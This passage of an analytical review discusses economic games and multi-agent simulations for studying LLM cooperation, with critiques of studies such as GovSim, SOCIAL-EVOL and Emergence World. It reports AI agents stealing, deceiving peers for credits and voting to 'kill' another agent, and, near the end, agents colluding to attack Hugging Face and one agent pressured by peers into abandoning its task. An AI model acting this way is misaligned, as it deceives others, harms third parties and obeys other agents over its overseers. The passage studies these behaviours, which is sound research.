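| O-Ring withdrawal and quality | −0.176 to −0.148 | −0.23 to −0.09 |
| O-Ring withdrawal and completeness | −0.254 to −0.210 | −0.34 to −0.12 |

Both associations with accuracy could then be due to chance, while the O-Ring associations with quality and completeness would remain. The correction is approximate because some models appeared in as few as six combinations and others in well over a hundred. The regression also includes eleven measures of each model, which is a lot for a sample of 41 models.

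Regression can give misleading estimates when two games are nearly the same, as the two common-pool games are. Taking one standard deviation more in the game without fines was associated with a quality score 0.651 higher, and taking one standard deviation more in the game with fines with a score 0.520 lower. Taken literally, a difference of two standard deviations in the first game would change a report's score by 1.3, more than the full range of the 0-to-1 scale. Models that take a lot in one game probably take a lot in the other, so the regression has to estimate each effect from the few models that behave differently in the two. For a model that takes one standard deviation more in both, the effects largely cancel, leaving an increase of 0.13.

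Even if the O-Ring result is real, its meaning is unclear. A player who withdraws units pays for each one and puts it into the team's work, although Kumar and colleagues sometimes write as if withdrawing meant greed or leaving the team. Withdrawing more is an improvement for a model that starts below 6 but a waste for one that starts above it. A negative coefficient therefore does not by itself support the claim in their abstract that models investing in team production write better reports.

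Several small models, including Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 1B, may simply have been choosing the largest number available, which would also fit the data. They took nearly everything from the common pool, put nearly maximum effort into the weakest-link game, and contributed about 9 tokens per round to the collective-risk game when 1 was enough. By the usual labels, they were selfish in the first game and extremely cooperative in the other two. Kumar and colleagues note that these models did not distinguish between the games, and a model that ignores the rules of a game might well ignore the instructions for a report. Controlling for size and benchmark scores reduces this problem but may not remove it. A researcher could test the explanation by reversing the scales, for instance by asking how many tokens to leave in the pool instead of how many to take.

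Some agents may also have received the wrong rules. The printed prompt for the public goods game gives the group size as eight, although the standard design has five players. The researchers give the fair contribution in the collective-risk game as about 1.25 tokens per round, which is correct for eight players but should be 1 for ten.

In most of the games, an agent can earn more for itself at the others' expense, but the agents writing reports had no private earnings, so a selfish agent had nothing to gain by using up the budget. The report-writing job tests coordination, thrift and competence, and perhaps only a little of what economists mean by cooperation.

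### Changing the behaviour instead of comparing models

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that comparing models can show only an association. In one part of their study, they avoid this problem by changing the prompt while keeping the same model. They asked agents to think about what the other players believed and intended, which psychologists call theory of mind. In the games, this moved play towards the best group outcome by 3.5 per cent of the gap between that outcome and the non-cooperative one. In the reports, it raised completeness by 0.023 but had no credible effect on accuracy or quality. It also did not noticeably change how the teams passed work to one another.

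This is a mild warning against assuming that whatever improves play will improve work. The effect in the games was so small that it might not have been visible in the reports even if it had carried over in full.

Kumar and colleagues recommend the games as a quick way to screen models before deploying them in teams. Playing all six once takes a median of 1.5 minutes, while a single report takes 10.4. But they find that a reliable profile needs about 20 repetitions, which take as long as three reports. A developer with one job in mind might learn more from watching the model try that job three times. The games would be more useful to someone who wants one profile for many jobs, if the profile predicts how new models perform. To test this, a researcher could leave out one family of models at a time, fit the regression to the other eleven, and see whether adding the game scores improves the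 predictions for the missing family.

### Does moral training in a game carry over?

Training is a stronger test than prompting because it can change the agent a great deal, and comparing the agent before and after shows what the training did. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant and colleagues fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter language model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using moral reward formulas of the kind described earlier. They then tested it on four other two-player games with different payoffs, and some of the moral strategies carried over. Moral rewards could also make an agent unlearn a selfish strategy it had learned from the ordinary payoffs.

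However, transferring learned behaviour to another payoff table is a modest achievement. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games are too similar to prove that the model has learned anything general. It also criticises the method for rewarding only the final choice, not the reasoning behind it.

The results partly support this objection. The model trained on the utilitarian reward cooperated whatever the payoffs were, so it may have learned to prefer one kind of action without learning to compare total welfare. The gift game from the fourth section would distinguish these two possibilities, because each gift there lowers the total and a utilitarian would keep the points. The model's behaviour also changed when the researchers swapped the labels used for the two actions in training, which suggests that it had partly learned to respond to the labels themselves. The researchers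 trained only one small model, so the results may not hold for others.

*Pedagogical Games*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tests behaviour much further from the training game. It describes fine-tuning a language model on purely numerical games, with no moral content in the text, and then testing it in interactive environments with unrelated subject matter. Harmful actions fell by up to 35 per cent, but only after training on repeated public goods games, not pairwise games of reciprocity. The complexity of the environment also had to suit the model's ability.

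If the result holds up, it is the best evidence so far that a model can learn something in a small game that matters outside it. The results may differ between the games because a model can solve a pairwise game by responding to its partner's last move, and that rule has no obvious use where there is no such partner. In a public goods game, each choice affects several people at once, so the model may learn to give weight to effects on others. This explanation is a guess, but a researcher could test it with a pairwise game in which responding to the partner's last move earns no reward.

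"Up to 35 per cent" describes the best case, and the best of several results tends to be partly due to luck, as Zhu and Chang found when they repeated their most successful cases. If the reduction is relative, its absolute size depends on the starting rate. It could be a fall from 20 harmful actions in a hundred to 13, or from 2 to 1.3.

An agent can also do less harm by doing less of everything. Suppose it attempts 100 actions before training, 20 of them harmful, and 65 afterwards, 13 of them harmful. The number of harmful actions has fallen by 35 per cent, but one in five actions is still harmful. Reporting completed tasks alongside harmful actions would reveal this. Training a second copy of the model on the same games with the ordinary payoffs would show whether the moral reward caused the improvement or whether any training on such games would have.

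Lessons from games can also do harm, as the written lessons did in Madmoun and Lahlou's experiment. The comparison with fine-tuning is loose, because those lessons were only text in a prompt, whereas fine-tuning changes the model itself. But anyone who trains a model on small games should look for harmful transfer as carefully as for useful transfer, including in settings where cooperating is wrong. For example, a model that has learned always to contribute to its group could also cooperate in fixing prices.

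## How do small games and large social simulations work together?

In a small game, the researcher decides in advance everything an agent can do. A player who can only cooperate or defect can't lie about being poor, or promise somebody work in return for a vote. Agents in a social simulation can talk, trade, form alliances, hold elections and act on something that happened two weeks earlier, so they may do things nobody thought of testing.

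This freedom makes causes harder to identify. If a simulated town collapses, the reason might be the model, the roles, the tools or one early quarrel. The usual remedy is to repeat the run and change one thing at a time, but repeating a large world takes many model calls. For their main comparison in *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) ran twelve worlds of six agents, which took 18,349 calls to language models, or about 1,500 per world. A thirty-round game against a scripted opponent takes only thirty calls, so each of these small worlds used as many calls as about fifty such games.

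A simulation can also have many agents but few possible actions, or the reverse. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, but their programs played only simple games. The towns described below have ten agents and more than a hundred possible actions.

### Start simple or start descriptive?

Long before language models existed, modellers disagreed about how much detail to include. In *The Complexity of Cooperation* (1997), Axelrod recommended the army slogan "keep it simple, stupid", or KISS. Bruce Edmonds and Scott Moss replied in *From KISS to KIDS* (2005) that modellers should "keep it descriptive, stupid".

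The best argument for starting with a simple model is that researchers can explain its results. If a model with three assumptions produces a surprising result, they can remove the assumptions one at a time to find out which is responsible. This is impractical with three hundred assumptions, and the simulated society may be as hard to understand as a real one. Simple models are also easier for other people to rebuild and check.

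Edmonds and Moss argue that being simple doesn't make a model more likely to be true. Nobody knows in advance which features of a social system matter, so a researcher who starts with only a few is guessing that the rest don't. Adding details later may not correct a bad guess, because researchers tend to keep adjusting the model they have. Edmonds and Moss would start with whatever the evidence describes, including what participants say about their own behaviour, and simplify only when the model and the evidence justify it.

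Their case is strongest when there is a real system to describe, such as a particular fishery. It gives much less support to an invented town of language-model agents, which is elaborate but not descriptive in their sense, because its details come from the designer's imagination. But if the aim is to find out what a group of AI agents might do with certain tools, then giving them those tools describes the case, and a payoff table would leave out what is being studied.

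### A shared lake and a labour strike

GovSim, introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), is only slightly larger than a standard game. Five language-model agents share a resource, such as a lake holding up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents choose how much to catch, and then discuss the results. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tonnes, and the lake collapses if too few are left.

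If each agent catches 10 tonnes, the remaining 50 double to 100, so the group can continue indefinitely. If one agent takes 20 while the others take 10, the remaining 40 tonnes grow back to only 80. If everyone then takes only what the smaller stock can replace, each gets 8 tonnes a month instead of 10. The greedy agent gains 10 tonnes at first but loses 2 in every later month, so it comes out ahead only if fewer than five months remain. Early overfishing may therefore reflect poor foresight as much as a lack of goodwill.

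The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and most of them emptied the lake or used up the equivalent resource in the other scenarios. Even the best model kept the resource going for the full twelve months in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Without the discussions, the agents overused the resource more.

Piatti and colleagues also tried a moral argument by adding a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone caught more than a certain amount, there would be fewer fish next month. The resource then lasted about four months longer on average. This resembles the reasoning of homo moralis, who asks what would happen if the partner acted the same way. But the sentence also gave agents the safe catch limit, which weaker models may have been unable to work out. A fair control would give the same figure without mentioning what everyone else does, such as by stating that the lake can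 replace 50 tonnes a month.

Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind, allows more open-ended action. Agents describe what they do in ordinary language, and a "game master", usually another language model, works out what happens. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a 2024 contest based on the library. Entrants designed agents for social dilemmas told as stories. In one, workers facing a wage cut decide whether to strike, and the strike succeeds only if enough of them join. In others, friends try to agree on a pub, or traders haggle over prices.

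The organisers tested the agents in unfamiliar situations with unfamiliar partners, as in Melting Pot. They found that the agents fell well short of what reliable cooperation would require, especially when an agent had to persuade others or enforce a norm. A payoff table would have missed these weaknesses because an agent playing one has nobody to persuade. However, the game master adds another source of error. If it interprets the same speech differently in two runs, one agent may seem more persuasive than another by chance.

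### Moral types in a hunter-gatherer world

In a larger simulated world, researchers can study which kinds of behaviour survive. *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) returns to the hunter-gatherer setting of *Why Are We Moral?*. In its simulation, SOCIAL-EVOL, agents lose health over time and regain it by collecting plants or hunting. They can also share food, talk, rob, fight and have children, who inherit their parents' moral type.

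Each agent is one of four types. Universal agents help everyone, reciprocal agents help those who do the same, kin-focused agents help only relatives, and selfish agents help nobody, including their own children. The prompt assigns each agent its type, so the experiment tests which types last rather than whether language models are moral. Each run began with two agents of each type. For each type, the table shows how many runs still had a survivor after 80 steps.

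| Setting | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, two rounds of talk per step, types visible | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Scarce food | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| One round of talk per step | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Types hidden | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that universal and reciprocal morality lasted most reliably and that selection worked strongly against selfishness. The totals fit this fairly well. Universal agents survived in 12 of the 20 runs, reciprocal agents in 10, kin-focused agents in 8 and selfish agents in 4. But in the baseline, reciprocal agents survived no more often than selfish ones, and in the two harsher settings selfish agents outlasted kin-focused ones.

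The clearest result is that kin-focused agents did well when food and talk were plentiful and disappeared when either was scarce. All six of their successes came in the eight baseline runs and none in the eight harsher ones, a split that would occur by chance only about one time in 290 if the setting made no difference. Kin-focused agents also usually did well in baseline runs with two other models, Qwen-3.5 and Kimi-K2.5, but the researchers did not test those models in the harsher settings.

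Zhou and colleagues emphasise that working out whom to trust takes time and that a mistake can exclude a good partner. Universal agents avoid both problems because they help everybody, which could explain why they survived every run in which types were hidden. The evidence for this is still thin. Universal agents survived in eight of the twelve runs across the baseline and hidden-type settings. If hiding the types had no effect, all four hidden-type runs would be among those eight by chance about one time in seven.

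Agents in the setting with less communication could still see one another's types, so it seems to test what happens when it is harder to make arrangements, not when it is harder to judge character. Reciprocal agents survived slightly more often than universal ones in this setting.

A small game can test the cost of judging on its own. In this invented version, a share p of strangers will return a favour and the rest never will. Helping costs c, and a returned favour is worth b. An agent that helps everyone earns pb − c per meeting on average. An agent that first pays k to learn each stranger's type, and then helps only those who will return the favour, earns p(b − c) − k. Judging is therefore worthwhile only if

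k < (1 − p)c.

With c = 1, judging a stranger is worth up to 0.5 to an agent when half of all strangers reciprocate, but only up to 0.2 when 80 per cent do. Judging is less useful when more strangers reciprocate because there are fewer selfish agents to guard against. The formula leaves out competition between the types, which matters in SOCIAL-EVOL because food given to a selfish agent also feeds a competitor. Adding it would show whether universal helpers still do well.

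SOCIAL-EVOL includes its own small games, each built around a single decision. In one, a parent decides how much health to give a child, and kin-focused parents sometimes gave away almost all of their own. In a full run, a kin-focused agent also kept feeding its children until it could not recover and died. The small game helps explain that death because it shows that the agent's type was enough to produce such a sacrifice, even without the events of a long run.

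### Towns of ten agents

In May 2026 the company Emergence AI published results from much more open simulations. *EMERGENCE WORLD* describes five towns of ten agents each, which ran for 15 days. The agents had jobs such as scientist or conflict mediator, and could use more than 120 tools to move around, write, vote, trade and make friends. They also had to earn energy to stay alive. The rules banned theft, violence, arson and deception, but the agents had tools for punching, stealing and burning buildings.

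Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth mixed all four models. In the company's research paper, *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) checked deceptions against the simulation's records, and the table also includes the number they confirmed. The crime rates per agent per day are calculated from the company's totals.

| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Crimes per agent per day | Confirmed deceptions |
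|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 4.6 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about 4 days | 183 | at least 4.6 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 | at least 0.03 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | at least 2.3 | 12 |

The totals are misleading because some towns had much more time to accumulate crimes. Gemini's town had almost four times as many crimes as Grok's, but the rates were about the same. Claude's town had the most confirmed deceptions, mostly cases where agents begged for credits by falsely claiming to have none left. Yet its deception rate was 0.12 per agent per day, compared with at least 0.10 in Grok's town.

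The deception count shows why a larger world can be useful, because a test that measured only violence and theft would have found nothing wrong in Claude's town. The count also shows how hard open-ended behaviour is to score. An automatic classifier flagged 28 deceptions in the mixed town, but Akkil and colleagues could confirm only 12. Some of the others were true reports of thefts and fires.

The collapse of GPT-5-mini's town is a poor test of cooperation because the agents failed to do what they needed to do to stay alive. They may have been unable to manage so many tools. Akkil and colleagues also note that they chose the models for their lower cost, so the results may not hold for the same companies' best models.

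#### One published history per condition

Emergence AI ran each configuration "several times" and reports that the general outcome was consistent, but the published figures come from one representative run per condition, so each town counts as one observation rather than ten.

A single run can show that agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 can deceive one another for credits in a town without violence, but not how often they do so. If n independent runs all end in the same way, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the probability of that outcome has a lower limit of 0.05^(1/n), which is 5 per cent for one run, 37 per cent for three and 74 per cent for ten.

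This matters most for the company's claim that safe agents can learn bad behaviour from others. Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town but did commit some in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues count three in 8,168 actions, all by one of the two Claude agents. Its neighbours may have influenced it, but its role, an unusual event or chance could also explain the difference. To find out, a researcher could run many mixed towns and replace the most violent neighbours with peaceful scripted agents in half of them.

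Grok agents changed more, with violations falling from 4.6 per cent of actions in their own town to 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. But their own town lasted only about four days, so this compares a short crisis with a longer period in a different society. Agents with the same model also differed greatly. Of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town, one broke the rules in 7.8 per cent of its actions and another in 0.6 per cent, so the model alone cannot explain an agent's conduct. The breakdown by agent adds up to 237 violations in the mixed town, well below the 352 in the company's report.

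Five towns are too few to establish the "fundamental trade-off" between creativity and stability that the company's report describes. The report bases this claim on the town with the richest conversation also being the most violent, even though the company says in the same report that it does not present its findings as causal claims.

Emergence also has a commercial interest in the subject. It builds agents for businesses and systems to coordinate them, according to Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds*. Its chief executive, Satya Nitta, concluded that no safeguards within a model will be enough and that agents need a separate layer based on formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a system obeys certain rules. None of the five conditions compared towns with and without such a layer, though the advice may be good.

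A second version followed in September. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reports that it had seven towns, ran for 16 days, and included staged shocks such as phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. In one town, agents accepted false information without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. Staging an event is better than waiting for one because the researchers know when it happened and can choose who it affects. But measuring its effect requires several towns with the event and several matching towns without it. Barkley's article doesn't give the number of runs.

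### Removing features and adding them

Researchers can connect a large simulation to a small game by removing features from the simulation until an effect seen in it disappears, or by adding features to the game until its result changes.

Zhang and Shang removed features. Their agents started with 38 units of energy, lost 3 a day and used a little more for every call to the model. An agent that never worked would run out in less than 13 days. Each day there were three cybersecurity puzzles, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and solving them was the only way to create new energy. Agents could give energy away, and they elected a leader to decide who got the puzzles. Nobody told them to trade or help one another.

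Agents in these worlds gave each other energy, made loans and promised work in return for votes. Zhang and Shang then changed one feature at a time in groups of four worlds, and compared each group with four matching worlds:

- **No instruction to survive.** The agents still gave each other energy about as often as before.
- **Neutral words for leaders and elections.** The agents still competed for office.
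- **Energy without consequences.** The balances remained visible, but running out no longer mattered. Transfers fell from 41 to 1, while promises of work rose from 9 to 36.

The agents stopped giving each other energy when it was only a number on the screen, so they were probably not sharing just because stories about scarcity usually include it. They still competed for work.

But both changes depend on very few worlds. Of the 40 missing transfers, 39 came from the two worlds with GPT agents, and the whole increase in promises came from the two with DeepSeek agents. All agents in the worlds without energy consequences also survived for 25 days, which gave them more time to make promises, so the rate per living agent would be a better measure.

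The study's most convincing comparison kept elections but varied the leader's power. In six worlds the leader assigned the puzzles, and in six others the computer assigned them at random. Giving leaders this power increased inequality by 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 2.5 per cent of the possible ways of dividing the worlds between the two conditions would give a difference at least that large. Nearly all the increase was in energy inequality, and the number of puzzles each agent received became only slightly more unequal.

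Zhang and Shang also ran one world with no puzzles, and nobody in it gave away any energy. They interpret this as a sign that productive work matters. But two of the twelve worlds with puzzles had no energy transfers either, so the result could easily be chance.

Neither removing nor adding features one at a time is reliable on its own. Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher is studying whether gossip and the freedom to choose partners raise cooperation:

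| Features present | Cooperation if both are needed | Cooperation if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 20% |
| Gossip only | 20% | 70% |
| Choice of partner only | 20% | 70% |
| Both | 70% | 70% |

Suppose an outcome depends on two features of a simulation. If it needs both, a researcher who starts with neither and adds each separately will see no effect and may discard both. Removing each separately from the full simulation would show that both matter. If either feature is enough, adding each to the minimal version reveals its effect, but removing just one from the full simulation changes nothing. Researchers therefore have a practical reason to both add features to small games and remove them from large simulations, whether or not they accept Edmonds and Moss's argument.

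Testing every combination would avoid the problem but soon becomes impractical, since ten features that can each be present or absent make 1,024 worlds. A reasonable compromise is to use a few runs of a large simulation to pick two or three features that seem likely to matter, then test all their combinations in a small game.

### Agents that gave up their own task

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on separate cybersecurity tasks began to cooperate and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

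Some of the agents gave up their own chance of completing a task to help the group. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) describes one of the cases METR documented, in which an agent doubted whether an experiment was worth doing because it would effectively end the agent's run. Other agents repeatedly encouraged it, and it eventually went ahead.

Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University, offers three possible explanations. Training may have made the agents so agreeable that they give in to repeated requests. They may be imitating the many examples of solidarity and self-sacrifice in the human texts they learned from. Or their training may have rewarded groups of agents for reaching a shared goal. Rubin warns against assuming that the agents feel real solidarity.

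The agent went ahead after others urged it to. It may have been complying, or the others may have convinced it that the group would benefit. The case doesn't show which explanation is right, but a small game could distinguish between them. The following design is an illustration, and nobody has run it.

An agent is about to finish a harmless puzzle worth 10 points, and its prompt gives it no other goal. It can instead end its run, which gives up the 10 points but sends a clue to four other agents. The clue is worth either 5 points to each of them, for a net group gain of 10, or 1 point to each, for a net loss of 6. The researcher also varies whether the others plead for the clue, and whether the prompt describes only the points or tells a story about a stranded expedition. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only one that applies.

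| Version | Compliance | Imitation of human texts | Shared goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points only, no pleading, group loses | finish puzzle | finish puzzle | finish puzzle |
| Points only, pleading, group loses | give up | finish puzzle | finish puzzle |
| Story, no pleading, group loses | finish puzzle | give up | finish puzzle |
| Points only, no pleading, group gains | finish puzzle | finish puzzle | give up |

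An agent that gives up its puzzle in the first version has probably misunderstood the rules. The other agents' messages should contain no reasons, because a good argument might persuade an agent that isn't especially compliant. In a further version, the others could urge the agent to finish its own puzzle even though the group would gain if it sent the clue. A compliant agent would finish its puzzle, while one that cares about the group's total would still send the clue.

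Three kinds of message (none, pleading, and urging the agent to finish), two kinds of prompt and two values for the clue make twelve combinations. Running each combination 90 times takes 1,080 short games, which is manageable.

The prompt must also make clear that the agent will certainly finish its puzzle if it continues. In the incident, an agent with little chance of completing its task would have given up little by stopping. If its chance of success is q, it loses 10q points on average by giving up, and with a clue worth 1 point to each of four others, the group still gains whenever q is below 0.4. The apparent sacrifice may then be a sensible use of a run that would probably have failed.

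This game would show what the agent responds to, but not what caused it to respond that way. An agent might care about the group's total because it was trained on shared goals, or because human texts often recommend helping the greatest number. To test the training explanation, a researcher could train two copies of an open model on the same team tasks, rewarding one for its own results and the other for the team's. If only the copy rewarded for team results then gave up its puzzle when the group gained, training on shared goals would be enough to produce the behaviour. That wouldn't prove that OpenAI's agents acquired it this way.

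The researcher could next add features of the incident to the game. Shared history is a good candidate, because the agents had been exchanging discoveries and one of them might have been returning a favour. The other agents could give the player a useful clue early in half the games, and the computer could give the same clue in the rest. If agents give up their puzzles more often when the clue came from the others, reciprocity is part of the explanation. Ordinary self-interest can't explain this difference, because an agent whose run has ended can't receive anything in return.

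If OpenAI kept a complete record, it could also test this by restarting the agent many times in a sealed copy of the environment. Each run would start just before the others began to encourage the agent, and their messages would be deleted in half the runs. If the agent ended its run equally often with and without the messages, persuasion would not be the reason for its sacrifice.
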